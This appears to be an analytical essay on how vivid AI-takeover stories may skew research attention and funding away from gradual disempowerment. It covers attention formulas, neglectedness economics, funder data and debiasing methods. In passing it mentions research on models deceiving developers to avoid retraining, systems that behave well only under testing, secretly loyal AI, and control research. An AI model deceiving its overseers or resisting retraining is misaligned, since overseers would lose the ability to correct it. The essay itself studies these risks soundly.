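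Our forecaster considers her two scenarios equally likely, so under the simpler formula she should divide her time in proportion to how bad each would be. To justify an 80–20 split, she would have to think a takeover four times as bad as the other scenario. If she rated the losses at 100 and 40, she should spend about 71% of her time on takeover, so her actual 80% would be only slightly too high.

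The formula doesn't include the quality of the story, so a gripping novel about an AI takeover shouldn't lead researchers to spend more time on that scenario. Lieder and colleagues suggest that people approximate the method through memory, because extreme events leave stronger memories than ordinary ones. This probably works quite well in everyday life, where the most upsetting experiences often have the most at stake, but it works less well if the strongest memories come from fiction.

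Lieder and colleagues also tested whether people overestimate how common extreme events are, by asking 78 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced each of 37 events in 2015. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate how common it was, with a correlation of 0.46. Their estimates for murder were about 160 times too high on average, while those for headaches were slightly too low. Murders are also much rarer than headaches, and people may overestimate rare things in general, so extremity may not explain the whole gap. But Lieder and colleagues cite other experiments in which people overestimated extreme outcomes that were no rarer than moderate ones.

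Their theory predicts such errors because the correction is imperfect when someone imagines only a few outcomes, and becomes more accurate as the number grows. This excuses a person with ten seconds to decide whether to cross a road much better than it excuses a forecaster with a year to write a report.

Lieder and colleagues also have a version for choosing between two options, which may be more relevant to research. In this version, the attention an outcome deserves depends on how much the choice would change it, so even an enormous catastrophe deserves little thought if the choice would hardly affect it. Suppose a funder is deciding whether to pay for a programme that would reduce the sudden loss in the table from 100 to 95 and the gradual loss from 40 to 20, and leave the mild one unchanged. Multiplied by their probabilities, the reductions of 5 and 20 come to 0.1 and 2, so the funder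 should spend about 95% of the time thinking about the gradual loss.

### Dismissing a danger too easily

Attention can also be skewed away from catastrophes. Huw Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, who had earlier co-written a reply to *Nature*'s editorial about "AI doomsday", thinks the journal's editors overlooked this when they dismissed warnings about extinction as fearmongering.

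His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in its booster rockets, warned the day before the January 1986 launch that the seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials said they were appalled by the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers, and the shuttle exploded with seven people on board. NASA's management had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman consulted for the official inquiry estimated the risk at about one in 100.

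Price thinks the burden of proof should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because it would be much worse to send home someone who was. Courts do the opposite and let some guilty people go, because it is worse to punish the innocent. With human extinction, wrongly ignoring a warning would be far worse than wrongly investigating one. So he thinks people who want to set the risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want to take it seriously, and he doesn't accept that this is unfair.

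Price suggests commercial aviation, with about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude guide to how low the bar for taking a risk seriously should be. Scaling the risk strictly by the number of deaths would lower the bar further, turning NASA's target for seven lives into roughly one in 114 trillion for eight billion. Almost any story about the end of the world would then clear it, and anyone could demand attention by inventing a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price considers it a reasonable objection in general but says it isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

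That reply makes his argument depend on expert judgement, and the experts may have been reading the same stories as everyone else. Even so, it is hard to see how an editor at *Nature* could be certain enough that the experts are all wrong.

His principle is a test of which risks deserve to be taken seriously, and both of the forecaster's scenarios easily meet its threshold. She would be at fault under it if she ignored gradual disempowerment completely, especially if she agreed with Kulveit and colleagues that it could end in extinction. But the principle doesn't determine whether she should spend 8 hours on it or 20.

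### When criticism is fair

Someone can spend their time badly without deserving blame for it. Hear This Idea notes that if prejudice can lie in the order in which true information comes to mind, it is much less clear who is to blame, because the news or a library's selection of books may shape that order. For example, a person who learned about AI from videos about rogue machines didn't choose what the video makers found profitable.

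It seems fair to fault the forecaster only if she could have detected the skew, could have corrected it, and had a role that made it her responsibility. She can easily detect a skew in her own diary by adding up the hours, but a skew in the whole field is much harder to detect. A researcher who chose a topic in 2020 couldn't consult the counts of safety papers described earlier, because the first of them came out in 2024.

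Whether a researcher could have corrected an oversight depends partly on whether we are criticising her choice of work or what catches her interest. She can decide to work on something else, unless her grant forbids it, but she can't simply decide what will interest her. Archer, in *Salience and what matters*, nevertheless thinks we are often right to hold people responsible for what they notice. She describes someone at a political rally who agrees with the speaker so strongly that they miss an obvious gap in the argument. We might fault the listener for not having practised paying closer attention in the past, but Archer thinks we also criticise the failure to notice in its own right. She thinks we can do so because what people notice in such cases reflects what they think matters, and they can reconsider that.

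If Archer is right, the forecaster's habits may show that she doesn't really consider the two scenarios equally important, whatever she says. But what catches someone's attention doesn't always match their values. Munton's example, as Hear This Idea reports it, is a committed feminist who finds herself noticing other women's appearance even though she believes it is irrelevant. Archer says that one lapse tells us little if it is out of character, but the forecaster's 32 hours are a pattern she repeats every week.

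Siegel's move from rational minds to particular jobs is most useful for the last condition. A researcher hired to test whether models deceive their users can reasonably spend the whole week on that, but someone compiling a list that claims to cover all AI risks can't leave out the dull ones. Price makes a similar point about institutions. When he wrote, he saw no established body with the job of assessing warnings about AI, and he concluded that the responsibility fell on whoever had influence over the debate, including *Nature*.

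So whether the forecaster can be blamed for how she divides her time can depend on her job. If she publishes an overall estimate of the risk from AI, her readers rely on her to have studied both scenarios, and she has no technical or contractual excuse for neglecting one. If she is a doctoral student whose grant pays only for work on takeover, the blame should fall on the funder who wrote the terms, provided that the funder could find out what everyone else was paying for.

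## Choosing neglected risks on purpose

Some funders and career advisers check what others already fund and deliberately favour problems that get little money or work. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, warns in *How to choose which world problem to focus on* that people tend to work on whichever issue grabs their attention first. That is usually an issue everybody already talks about, so it is probably not the one where they could do the most good. If gripping stories draw people to AI takeover, looking for neglected risks should draw some of them away, even if nobody can prove that the stories were the cause.

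### Three factors that multiply

The usual tool for this is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which Holden Karnofsky developed around 2013 at GiveWell Labs (later Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving). In the informal version, people ask how big a problem is, how easily they could make progress on it, and how few resources it gets. *A framework for comparing global problems*, by 80,000 Hours, sets out a more precise version and warns that the informal one can lead to double counting. For example, someone might call a risk tractable because nobody has done the easy projects yet, then credit it again for being neglected.

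Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on these questions at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defined the factors more exactly in late 2014:

importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

When we multiply them, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel:

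importance × tractability × neglectedness = good done / extra dollar.

A donor wants to know the product of the three factors, which are often easier to estimate separately. An extra $1 million adds 1% to the resources of a $100 million field and 20% to those of a $5 million field, so the smaller field is 20 times as neglected. Neglectedness here depends on a field's resources, not on how much people talk about it.

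### Why an extra dollar does less in a crowded field

The case for favouring neglected problems depends on diminishing returns, because the definitions alone don't rule out that these problems are less tractable by just as much. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that in a field with many different one-off problems, such as an area of research or lobbying, results grow roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. His evidence included data on drug approvals and the history of research progress.

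A simple case shows why a logarithm might be reasonable. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will cost $1 million or $1 billion to solve. There are about ten doublings between those figures, and we assume each is equally likely to be the one that solves it. Going from $1 million to $2 million then buys a 10% chance of success for $1 million, while going from $256 million to $512 million buys the same chance for $256 million.

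If *x* is the money already spent, the share of the problem solved is *k* × ln *x* plus a constant, where *k* measures tractability. The slope of ln *x* is 1/*x*, so for a problem of importance *I*,

value of an extra dollar = *I* × *k* / *x*.

The value of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the money already spent. If a field's budget doubles, its next dollar does half as much good.

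Suppose there are two equally important risks, a crowded one that gets $100 million a year and a neglected one that gets $5 million but is ten times harder to reduce. If *k* is 1 for the crowded risk and 0.1 for the neglected one, an extra dollar is worth 1/100 = 0.01 on the crowded risk and 0.1/5 = 0.02 on the neglected one. It does twice as much good on the neglected risk, despite the difficulty.

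But this advantage disappears quickly. Once the neglected risk gets $10 million, an extra dollar does the same good on either risk. If someone could divide the whole $105 million afresh, the best split would be proportional to *k*, with about $95.5 million for the crowded risk and $9.5 million for the neglected one. The neglected risk was getting only about half of its best share, though that share is still just a tenth of the crowded risk's.

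The mistake also wastes less money than the factor of two suggests. Under this formula, the original split of $105 million does as much good as $103.3 million divided perfectly, so the skew wastes about $1.7 million. A skewed split wastes much more when the neglected problem is as tractable as the crowded one.

### When neglect is a bad guide

Some work achieves little until a lot of it is done. In early 2020, a second million dollars for a COVID-19 vaccine would barely have changed the chance of vaccinating the world, because delivering billions of doses costs far more than that. A treaty on AI may be similar if it works only when every major power signs. Defenders of the framework reply that the logarithm is a default for problems we know little about, and that anyone who knows more should drop it. They add that early spending can help by attracting later spending. Both replies seem right,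 but they mean a donor has to look at the particular project. A dataset on how much governments delegate to AI would be useful on its own, whereas a heavy tax on AI profits in one country might just drive the companies abroad.

Neglect can also be a sign that a problem is hopeless. In a note to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the biggest and most neglected issues tend to be less solvable. The formula accounts for this by including tractability, but only if tractability is estimated well. In the example, the neglected risk loses its advantage if it turns out to be 20 times harder than the crowded one instead of ten times harder.

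It helps to ask why people avoid a problem. The fact that they find it boring is almost no evidence about whether they could solve it, but if they can't measure progress, that is a reason to expect slow progress. Counts of research papers suggest that people avoid structural risks for the second reason.

Multiplying average scores can also mislead, because the factors may be correlated. *Biases in our estimates of Scale, Neglectedness and Solvability?* points out that people usually treat them as uncorrelated, and that the resulting error has no fixed limit. Suppose an analyst thinks a risk is equally likely to be huge and hard to reduce (importance 10, tractability 1) or small and easy to reduce (importance 1, tractability 10). The product is 10 either way. But if she averages each factor first, she gets 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30, and rates the risk about three times too highly.

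How neglected a problem looks also depends heavily on how we define it. 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by defining it differently. By its own figures, the world spent about $130 billion on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks in 2024. The biosecurity expert Greg Lewis estimated $1–10 billion when he tried to count only what would help against the worst pandemics. 80,000 Hours thinks the measures that look most effective against those pandemics probably get under $100 million. Pandemics therefore look roughly 1,300 times as neglected under the narrowest definition as under the broadest.

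Relabelling does no harm if the analyst is consistent. If she splits a risk with a budget of $100 million into two equal halves, each half has half the importance and half the money, so *I*/*x* stays the same. Relabelling inflates *I*/*x* only when someone counts the money for a narrow problem and the harm from a broad one. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) is open about how broadly she counts, writing that lots of people in governments, universities and civil society work on the concentration of power in general, but only a few dozen on the kind that AI could cause. For gradual disempowerment, a fair count would give at least some weight to labour economists, competition lawyers and people who defend elections.

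Another danger is that too many people will rush to fill the same gap. Suppose 50 donors read the analysis of the two risks above, and each gives $400,000 to the neglected one without asking what the others plan. Its budget rises to $25 million, and an extra dollar now does two and a half times as much good on the crowded risk as on the formerly neglected one. Donors can avoid this by sharing their plans. People choosing careers can't easily do that, but they differ more from one another. 80,000 Hours tells readers that even those who accept its list shouldn't all work on the top problem. It thinks an excellent opportunity on a lower-ranked issue is better than a mediocre one at the top.

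Judgements of neglect also go out of date, and in AI they do so quickly. In an older profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours put spending on the worst AI risks at about $50 million in 2020. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest of the main donors, lists about $550 million of giving for 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026, 36 times the 2020 figure. (Many of its figures are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.) If nothing else had changed, a dollar today would do a thirty-sixth as much good as it did in 2020, but advanced AI now looks much closer, which makes the work more urgent, and the later total covers a wider range of work. Even so, a judgement from 2021 that AI safety is neglected needs to be checked again.

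### Neglected because it is vague

The objection most relevant to gradual scenarios is that researchers have a good reason to avoid them. On this view, the scenarios are too vague for anyone to say how likely they are or what would prevent them, so more funding would produce more essays without reducing the risk.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, made this complaint more specific in August 2026. He argues that the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues use only positive feedback, in which each harm makes the next one worse. For example, people who lose their jobs lose political influence, which makes it easier to automate more jobs. He thinks a realistic scenario also needs negative feedback. People who lose their jobs may form unions, vote out the government or sabotage the machines, and any of these could slow the process.

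He lists several mechanisms the scenarios leave out or barely use. People respond to what they believe AI is doing as well as to what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. They organise, as the Luddites, English textile workers, did against power looms in 1811–1812 and Hollywood writers did against AI in 2023. Countries differ, so a "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to overcome both the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of its economy. People who feel that someone is taking away a freedom often fight to get it back, which psychologists call reactance.

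Jedlička expects the future to branch. He also proposes a "social singularity", a point at which fear or hope about superintelligence changes society enough to redirect AI development, perhaps before anyone builds it. A prediction that humans will be disempowered could then prove false because it provoked resistance.

His criticism is partly right. Whether people would resist is the central question about gradual disempowerment, and leaving most of the resistance out of a scenario means assuming that they mostly wouldn't. Local opposition to data centres in 2026 shows that people can resist AI quickly and strongly, at least where they can see the harm.

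But his mechanisms would not all have the same effect. He expects some people to defend AI because they have become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their income. Another mechanism, early choices that become hard to reverse, would help make disempowerment permanent. He admits that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. He also notes that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolt, which they expect AI-equipped security forces to contain, and Kasirzadeh's own story ends in riots and wars. He lists things that could change the course of events but doesn't say when each would be strong enough to do so. He acknowledges that he has not turned this list into a procedure for building scenarios, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before a sudden revolt.

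*Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, a post that appeared before his critique, partly answers it. In it, one of Kulveit's co-authors agrees that their paper was mostly about how things might go wrong and promises more formal work. The co-author also proposes a range of projects and writes that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10–20 hours. If that is true, the field is less stuck than the objection suggests, although small projects may not add up to a way of preventing disempowerment.

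Some of the remedies are more definite than others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human and AI influence over the economy, culture and politics, taxing AI revenue progressively, requiring human oversight by law, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. A finance ministry could start drafting the tax now. It is much less clear how to begin on "ecosystem alignment", their term for keeping a whole society of people and machines in line with human values.

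A risk can also be vague because few people have worked on it. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared fears of an AI takeover to "worrying about overpopulation on Mars". Since then, researchers with money and time have turned parts of the takeover story into questions they can test, such as whether a model will deceive its developers to avoid retraining. Nobody knows whether similar effort would make gradual disempowerment clearer, but the early work need not take much money or time.

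Suppose a $2 million study has a one in five chance of finding a programme against gradual disempowerment that could use $20 million and do five times as much good per dollar as a funder's current grants. On average, the study gains the equivalent of

0.2 × $20 million × (5 − 1) = $16 million

in current grants, eight times its cost. It would break even with a chance of only one in 40. These numbers are invented, and the calculation fails if the scenario is so loose that no study could confirm or rule out anything. A funder could guard against that by asking applicants to name a mechanism, a number that would change if they were right, and a date by which it should have changed. For now, vagueness is a good reason to spend a few million dollars on finding out more before spending hundreds of millions on solutions.

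### How advisers rank the scenarios

80,000 Hours has called AI the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but for years it focused mainly on AI systems that seek power for themselves. In June 2025 it added power grabs by people who use AI, such as a company head or president who controls an army of loyal machines. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) says these power grabs might be even more important to consider working on than AI takeover, because so few people work on them, but that they may come to seem less pressing as more people look into them.

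The table shows where its more recent guide puts three AI scenarios. The guide has no separate estimate of how many people work on gradual disempowerment, so that number is missing.

| Scenario | Rating by 80,000 Hours | People working on it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of advanced AI | In the top three | About 1,000 |
| People using AI to concentrate power | In the top three | Tens |
| Gradual disempowerment | Emerging issue | – |

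The guide describes the top three, which also include engineered pandemics, as nearly tied. This is surprising if we take the framework literally. With 1,000 people on one problem and, say, 40 on another, an extra person should do 25 times as much good on the second, other things being equal. For the two to tie, importance multiplied by tractability would have to be 25 times lower for power concentration. 80,000 Hours may believe something like that, or it may not apply the formula so strictly. It gives power concentration its highest priority rating but thinks that, for now, most people should keep the risk in mind without working on it directly. One reason for caution is that clumsy efforts could backfire.

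80,000 Hours ranks gradual disempowerment lower and with less confidence. It says it is very uncertain how likely the various versions are, and lists four reasons to doubt that the problem is pressing: well-behaved AI systems might help people solve it, it might never become an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, and a future run by AI might not be so bad. It still suggests that the right person could do even more good by pioneering an emerging issue like this than by working on one of the top three.

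The boundary between the bottom two rows of the table is blurred. Hadshar's account of power concentration includes coups, economic forces and a loss of the public's ability to understand events. In an interview with Qureshi, she argued that such gradual changes could be just as dangerous as deliberate power grabs. In her announcement of the profile, *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, she listed the relative importance of power grabs and gradual disempowerment among the things she wished people understood better. A coup is much easier to picture than either of the slower processes, so vividness may have helped power grabs gain attention first. But their neglect is reason enough to choose them, and the same reason applies to gradual disempowerment.

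Forethought, a small research nonprofit, has also made power grabs a priority. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists plans for 2026 that include research on detecting AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person or group, and on deals with AI systems that could reduce the risk of a takeover. Manifund's *Research on how to navigate the transition* also lists work on the character that companies should give their AI systems. These plans don't show how Forethought would rank the scenarios against each other. Tom Davidson studies AI-enabled coups at Forethought, and the summary of his interview in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) describes the risk of such coups as possibly "comparably important" to that of misaligned AI.

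We shouldn't count these as independent verdicts. Will MacAskill co-founded 80,000 Hours and later established Forethought. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and the framework they share came from Coefficient's predecessor.

### Where the money and people go

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor to AI safety. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone.

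The announcement doesn't divide this money between takeover, power grabs and gradual disempowerment. The funder's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. Redwood Research, known for its work on controlling AI systems that may be working against their developers, is due to get more than $70 million over two years. Both grants fit the takeover story best, but alignment research could also help prevent power grabs if it revealed secret loyalties in AI systems. Another $68 million over three years is for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is adding research on the economics of AI. Its work could supply some of the measurements missing from research on gradual disempowerment.

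Other donors are growing too. The funder bulletin forecasts that Longview Philanthropy will go from $60 million in 2025 to $350 million in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation from nothing to $250 million. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that expects to give $100 million, concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AI systems. The last two closely match AI welfare and multi-agent risks, the rarest topics in the risk lists and legal documents. So at least one large donor is filling gaps that the document counts revealed, whatever its reasons.

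The workforce has grown much more slowly than the money. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical work. A commenter thought he had missed dozens of organisations, so the true number may be higher. Coefficient says that it is held back mainly by a shortage of staff, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. How neglected a risk is can therefore depend on whether we count dollars or people. An extra $1 million may achieve very little in a field that can't hire, while an economist who leaves another job to study gradual disempowerment helps with a staff shortage that the field has trouble fixing with its new money.

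## Methods for correcting a skewed view, and how well they work

A donor looking for neglected risks can choose only among those she has thought of, and she may misjudge how likely each one is. Psychologists, engineers and research funders have developed methods that could help with both problems. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from other subjects, such as basketball, torpedoes and train doors. People have tried a few of them on AI risk, but no published trial appears to have tested whether any of them corrects a skewed view of sudden versus gradual scenarios.

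### Explaining a second outcome

Picturing an outcome can make it seem more likely, as it did for the students who imagined Jimmy Carter winning. One remedy is to also explain how the opposite outcome could happen. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether explaining any plausible alternative would also work. They gave 307 students information about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter. Each firefighter had made two risky choices and two cautious ones, so nothing linked risk-taking to success.

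Some students explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why risk-taking might make no difference. Another group explained two of these possibilities, one after the other. All the students then judged the true relationship between risk-taking and firefighting performance on a scale from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), where 7 meant no relationship.

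| What the students explained | Average judgement |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.24 |
| Only why risk-takers might be better | 10.12 |
| Only why risk-takers might be worse | 5.87 |
| Only why it might make no difference | 8.10 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 8.24 to 8.93 |

The second explanation cancelled the effect of the first, whichever two possibilities the students explained. When the students gave reasons for their judgements, they were as likely to mention a possibility they hadn't explained as one they had. Hirt and Markman concluded that explaining a second outcome gets people to think of others on their own. In a later study, they found that the second outcome has to seem plausible for this to work.

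Someone who has just read about Sable could therefore write an account of gradual disempowerment, or of a future in which AI goes well, before estimating any probabilities. Actually writing it is probably important, because it is easy to agree with advice to consider alternatives and then do nothing. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) note that people have long received this general advice.

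The table also shows that the exercise removed the bias the researchers had just created but left an older one in place. Students who explained nothing saw a positive link that wasn't in the files, presumably because they already believed that firefighters need to take risks. Those who explained two possibilities ended up with much the same belief. For a reader who has watched films about killer robots since childhood, the exercise may likewise only restore the view those films gave her.

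Longer training may change long-standing habits. Sellier et al. (2019) studied games that warn players about biases and give them practice and personal feedback. Trained players later made better decisions in a case exercise, apparently because they looked less for evidence that confirmed their first idea. Nobody seems to have tested such games on forecasts about AI.

### Premortems and the "anything else" branch

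In a premortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed and works out why. Collins's *The premortem* lists the steps that psychologist Gary Klein recommends. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and each member privately writes down every reason they can think of. Members then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all of them are recorded, and the manager revises the plan. Members write alone first so that nobody can simply copy the first speaker.

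Klein wrote that a 1989 experiment improved people's ability to identify reasons correctly by 30%. Collins points out that the participants produced about 30% more reasons, and that the researchers never checked how good the reasons were.

A 2016 trial that Collins describes compared premortems with ordinary brainstorming. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 programme managers and engineers, looked for risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The premortem teams found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the surprises that had hit the real project behind the exercise. But the trial had only about 20 teams, or about ten for each method.

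Other trials measured confidence. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found that a premortem lowered students' confidence in a computer security plan, and that groups did no better than individuals. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident.

*Problems with Premortems* (2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence but also led people to blame more of their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They did not affect whether people acted to improve their results.

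A premortem, in which people assume that AI has ended in disaster and explain why, might not help much with a skew between scenarios, because they could still all write about a takeover. At an AI company, they might also blame a reckless competitor and overlook their own decision to drop human review. The leader could instead ask them to assume that humans have lost their influence, that no single event caused it and that every system worked as its makers intended. They would then have to explain a gradual failure, although no trial has tested this version.

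Another safeguard is to end every list of causes with "anything else". The fault-tree experiments suggest that the label alone does too little, since people moved very little of the omitted causes' probability into that category. A stricter version would require people to name something in the category before they estimate anything. They could also check how many of today's risks were missing from earlier lists. If three of the ten AI risks an organisation now considers most serious were missing from its list five years ago, 5% for "anything else" looks too low, and 30% would be a better starting point.

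### Starting from the system

To find out what could go wrong, engineers have long used fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through a design part by part. Both methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) similarly defines a risk scenario as an ordered chain of events from a single hazard to a concrete harm. Gradual disempowerment fits this definition badly because it doesn't start from a single hazard.

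System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed, centres on a diagram of who controls what. As Rismani, Dobbe and Moon explain in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw the controllers, what each one controls, and the commands and feedback between them. Then they look for commands that would be unsafe, and finally for reasons why a controller might give them.

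A city might let software decide benefit claims while officials keep the power to overrule it. The loss to prevent is people losing their income with nobody able to put it right. In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways.

| The officials ... | Example | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| fail to overrule the software when they should | A wrong refusal stands | No one on the staff can still assess a claim |
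| overrule it when they shouldn't | A correct payment stops | They misread the software's explanation |
| act at the wrong time | A tenant loses her home before the review | The software takes seconds and a review takes months |
| act for the wrong length of time | Weekly checks end after a quiet year | They take the lack of complaints as proof of safety |

The analyst has found several parts of a gradual scenario without needing a villain, a date or a plot.

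Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, used STPA to list ways that people could lose control of AI. The list includes entries that would suit a takeover story, such as a system that behaves well only during tests, and entries that would suit a gradual one, such as operators who know they should switch a system off but have come to depend on it. The team then applied the list to an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agents search chats for bomb threats. They found the list easy to use but did not compare it with any other method.

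They also studied only a simple arrangement in which humans control a system that contains AI. They left out interactions between AI agents, how managers and regulators influence one another, and systems with no single controller, all of which are central to gradual disempowerment. Rismani and her co-authors think STPA can detect hazards that build up from separate problems. Their evidence is three case studies: a warning system for infections in premature babies, an automatic insulin dispenser and an image generator.

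The only controlled comparison here did not involve AI. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision warnings. The students identified more distinct safety requirements with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) than with the two older methods, but beginners took longer with it. We can't tell from a count of requirements whether the extra ones would prevent accidents.

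*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the amount of material can grow exponentially. With ten commands, four ways for each to be unsafe and six yes-or-no conditions that might matter, an analyst has 10 × 4 × 2⁶ = 2,560 combinations to consider. A vivid story could again influence which ones she examines first. It could also influence which losses she lists. If she lists deaths but not people's loss of a say in how society works, she may never look for gradual disempowerment.

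### Separating stories from estimates

People who write a frightening scenario may be bad at judging how likely it is. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose having one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes while insurance underwriters independently estimate their probability and cost. They take the idea from an American programme in which insurers had to estimate their losses from an invented attack, where a car bomb scatters radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Nobody has yet tried the full proposal on AI.

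Its mathematics favours sudden events. Carpenter and colleagues describe the running total of gains and losses from a type of risk as

*X*(*t*) = *αt* + *σw*(*t*) − (*Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ),

where *αt* is a steady trend, *σw*(*t*) is random variation and each *Z* is a sudden loss. Their writers produce stories about the sudden losses. A slow loss of human influence would appear in the trend, which nobody has the job of writing about. Suppose that one catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost 500 units, while a slow decline costs 5 units every year. Both cost 5 units a year on average, but only the first would get a story. The remedy is simple enough: some of the writers could describe trends.

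Forecasters can also divide a scenario into conditional questions, such as how likely governments are to ignore voters if wages fall to a third of the economy. This should make a smooth story less persuasive, because forecasters have to estimate the probability of each step. But it can also make their overall estimate too low. A forecaster who gives four steps a 50% chance each gets about 6%. If the first step makes the others much more likely, the right figures might be 50%, 80%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to about 32%. In a related exercise on AI, the Forecasting Research Institute had sceptics and worried forecasters look for questions whose answers would change their minds, but neither group changed its views much.

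Anonymous rounds of expert judgement, as in the 2025 Delphi panel on AI risks, can reduce copying and social pressure, because an expert can admit in private that she takes a dull or speculative risk seriously. The panel had no comparison group that argued openly, so we can't tell whether anonymity changed its ranking. Anonymity also doesn't correct a bias that the experts share because they have all read the same books.

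Horizon scanning tries to bring in topics from outside the participants' shared reading. Participants collect early signs of change from many sources, then discuss and score them. Conservation scientists included microplastic pollution in their scan for 2010, well before it became a common concern, though one success is little evidence of how often such scans are right. *RiskLens* (2026) describes software that does similar work for AI designers. One program collects harmful consequences of technology from online articles, and another finds reports of past incidents that resemble a planned product. Programs that learn from the news will also overrepresent harms with an identifiable victim and date, as the news does.

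### Lotteries, reserved money and critics

Even a forecaster with a balanced view may study AI takeover if that is what funders pay for. One remedy is a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones directly, and draw lots among the rest. This stops reviewers from favouring familiar topics among proposals of similar quality. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013.

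A lottery among good proposals can't correct a skew in what people propose. Suppose 90 good proposals concern takeover and 10 concern gradual disempowerment, and a funder draws 20 winners. On average, 18 winners will concern takeover, and about one time in ten, all 20 will concern takeover. If the funder instead reserves four grants for gradual disempowerment, it will get four, but may have to accept weaker proposals or ones that researchers have merely relabelled. Neither method appears to have been tested on AI risk.

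A funder can also pay critics. Coefficient Giving, for example, offered prizes in 2023 for essays that might change its mind about AI. The *AI 2027* team planned prizes for alternative scenarios, which may correct a skewed view better. A critic who argues that takeover is unlikely still spends her time on takeover, as do the people who answer her. A funder could do more for neglected scenarios by paying her to look for what others have missed.

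### Telling better stories about slow risks

All these methods try to weaken the influence of stories, whereas the opposite approach is to tell good stories about the neglected risks. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars in summer 2020 about which stories people tell about AI and which are missing. One scholar said that the "wonderful stories" in books by Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark make superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", but that superintelligence is not necessarily the greatest risk.

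Most of the stories the scholars wanted, though, were about subjects other than slow risks, such as AI in art, health care, education and housework, and many of these were about its benefits. Some did want more stories about injustice, such as police using facial recognition on communities they already stop most often. The request closest to gradual disempowerment was for stories about how AI becomes part of the way civilisation runs, through factories, farms and the post. The scholar who made it was thinking of benefits, and admitted that the stories would be boring.

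The scholars also gave opinions on which stories were realistic, and some of those opinions now look less plausible. Almost all thought superintelligence belonged in fiction. One dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for humans as "absolute nonsense", five years before an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the scholars had chosen the public's stories in 2020, they might have replaced one skewed view with another.

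One of them wondered how differently people would see AI if the first story they met had been the film *WALL-E* instead of *The Terminator*. *WALL-E* includes a slow loss of human control. Its humans live in comfort on a spaceship where machines do everything, and have become too weak and distracted to run it themselves. But the plot depends on an autopilot that disobeys the captain, who wins by switching it off. The film-makers added this conflict to make a slow decline entertaining, and viewers may remember it instead of the decline.

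Chubb and colleagues did not test whether any new story changes what people think, and experiments on vivid messages have given mixed results.

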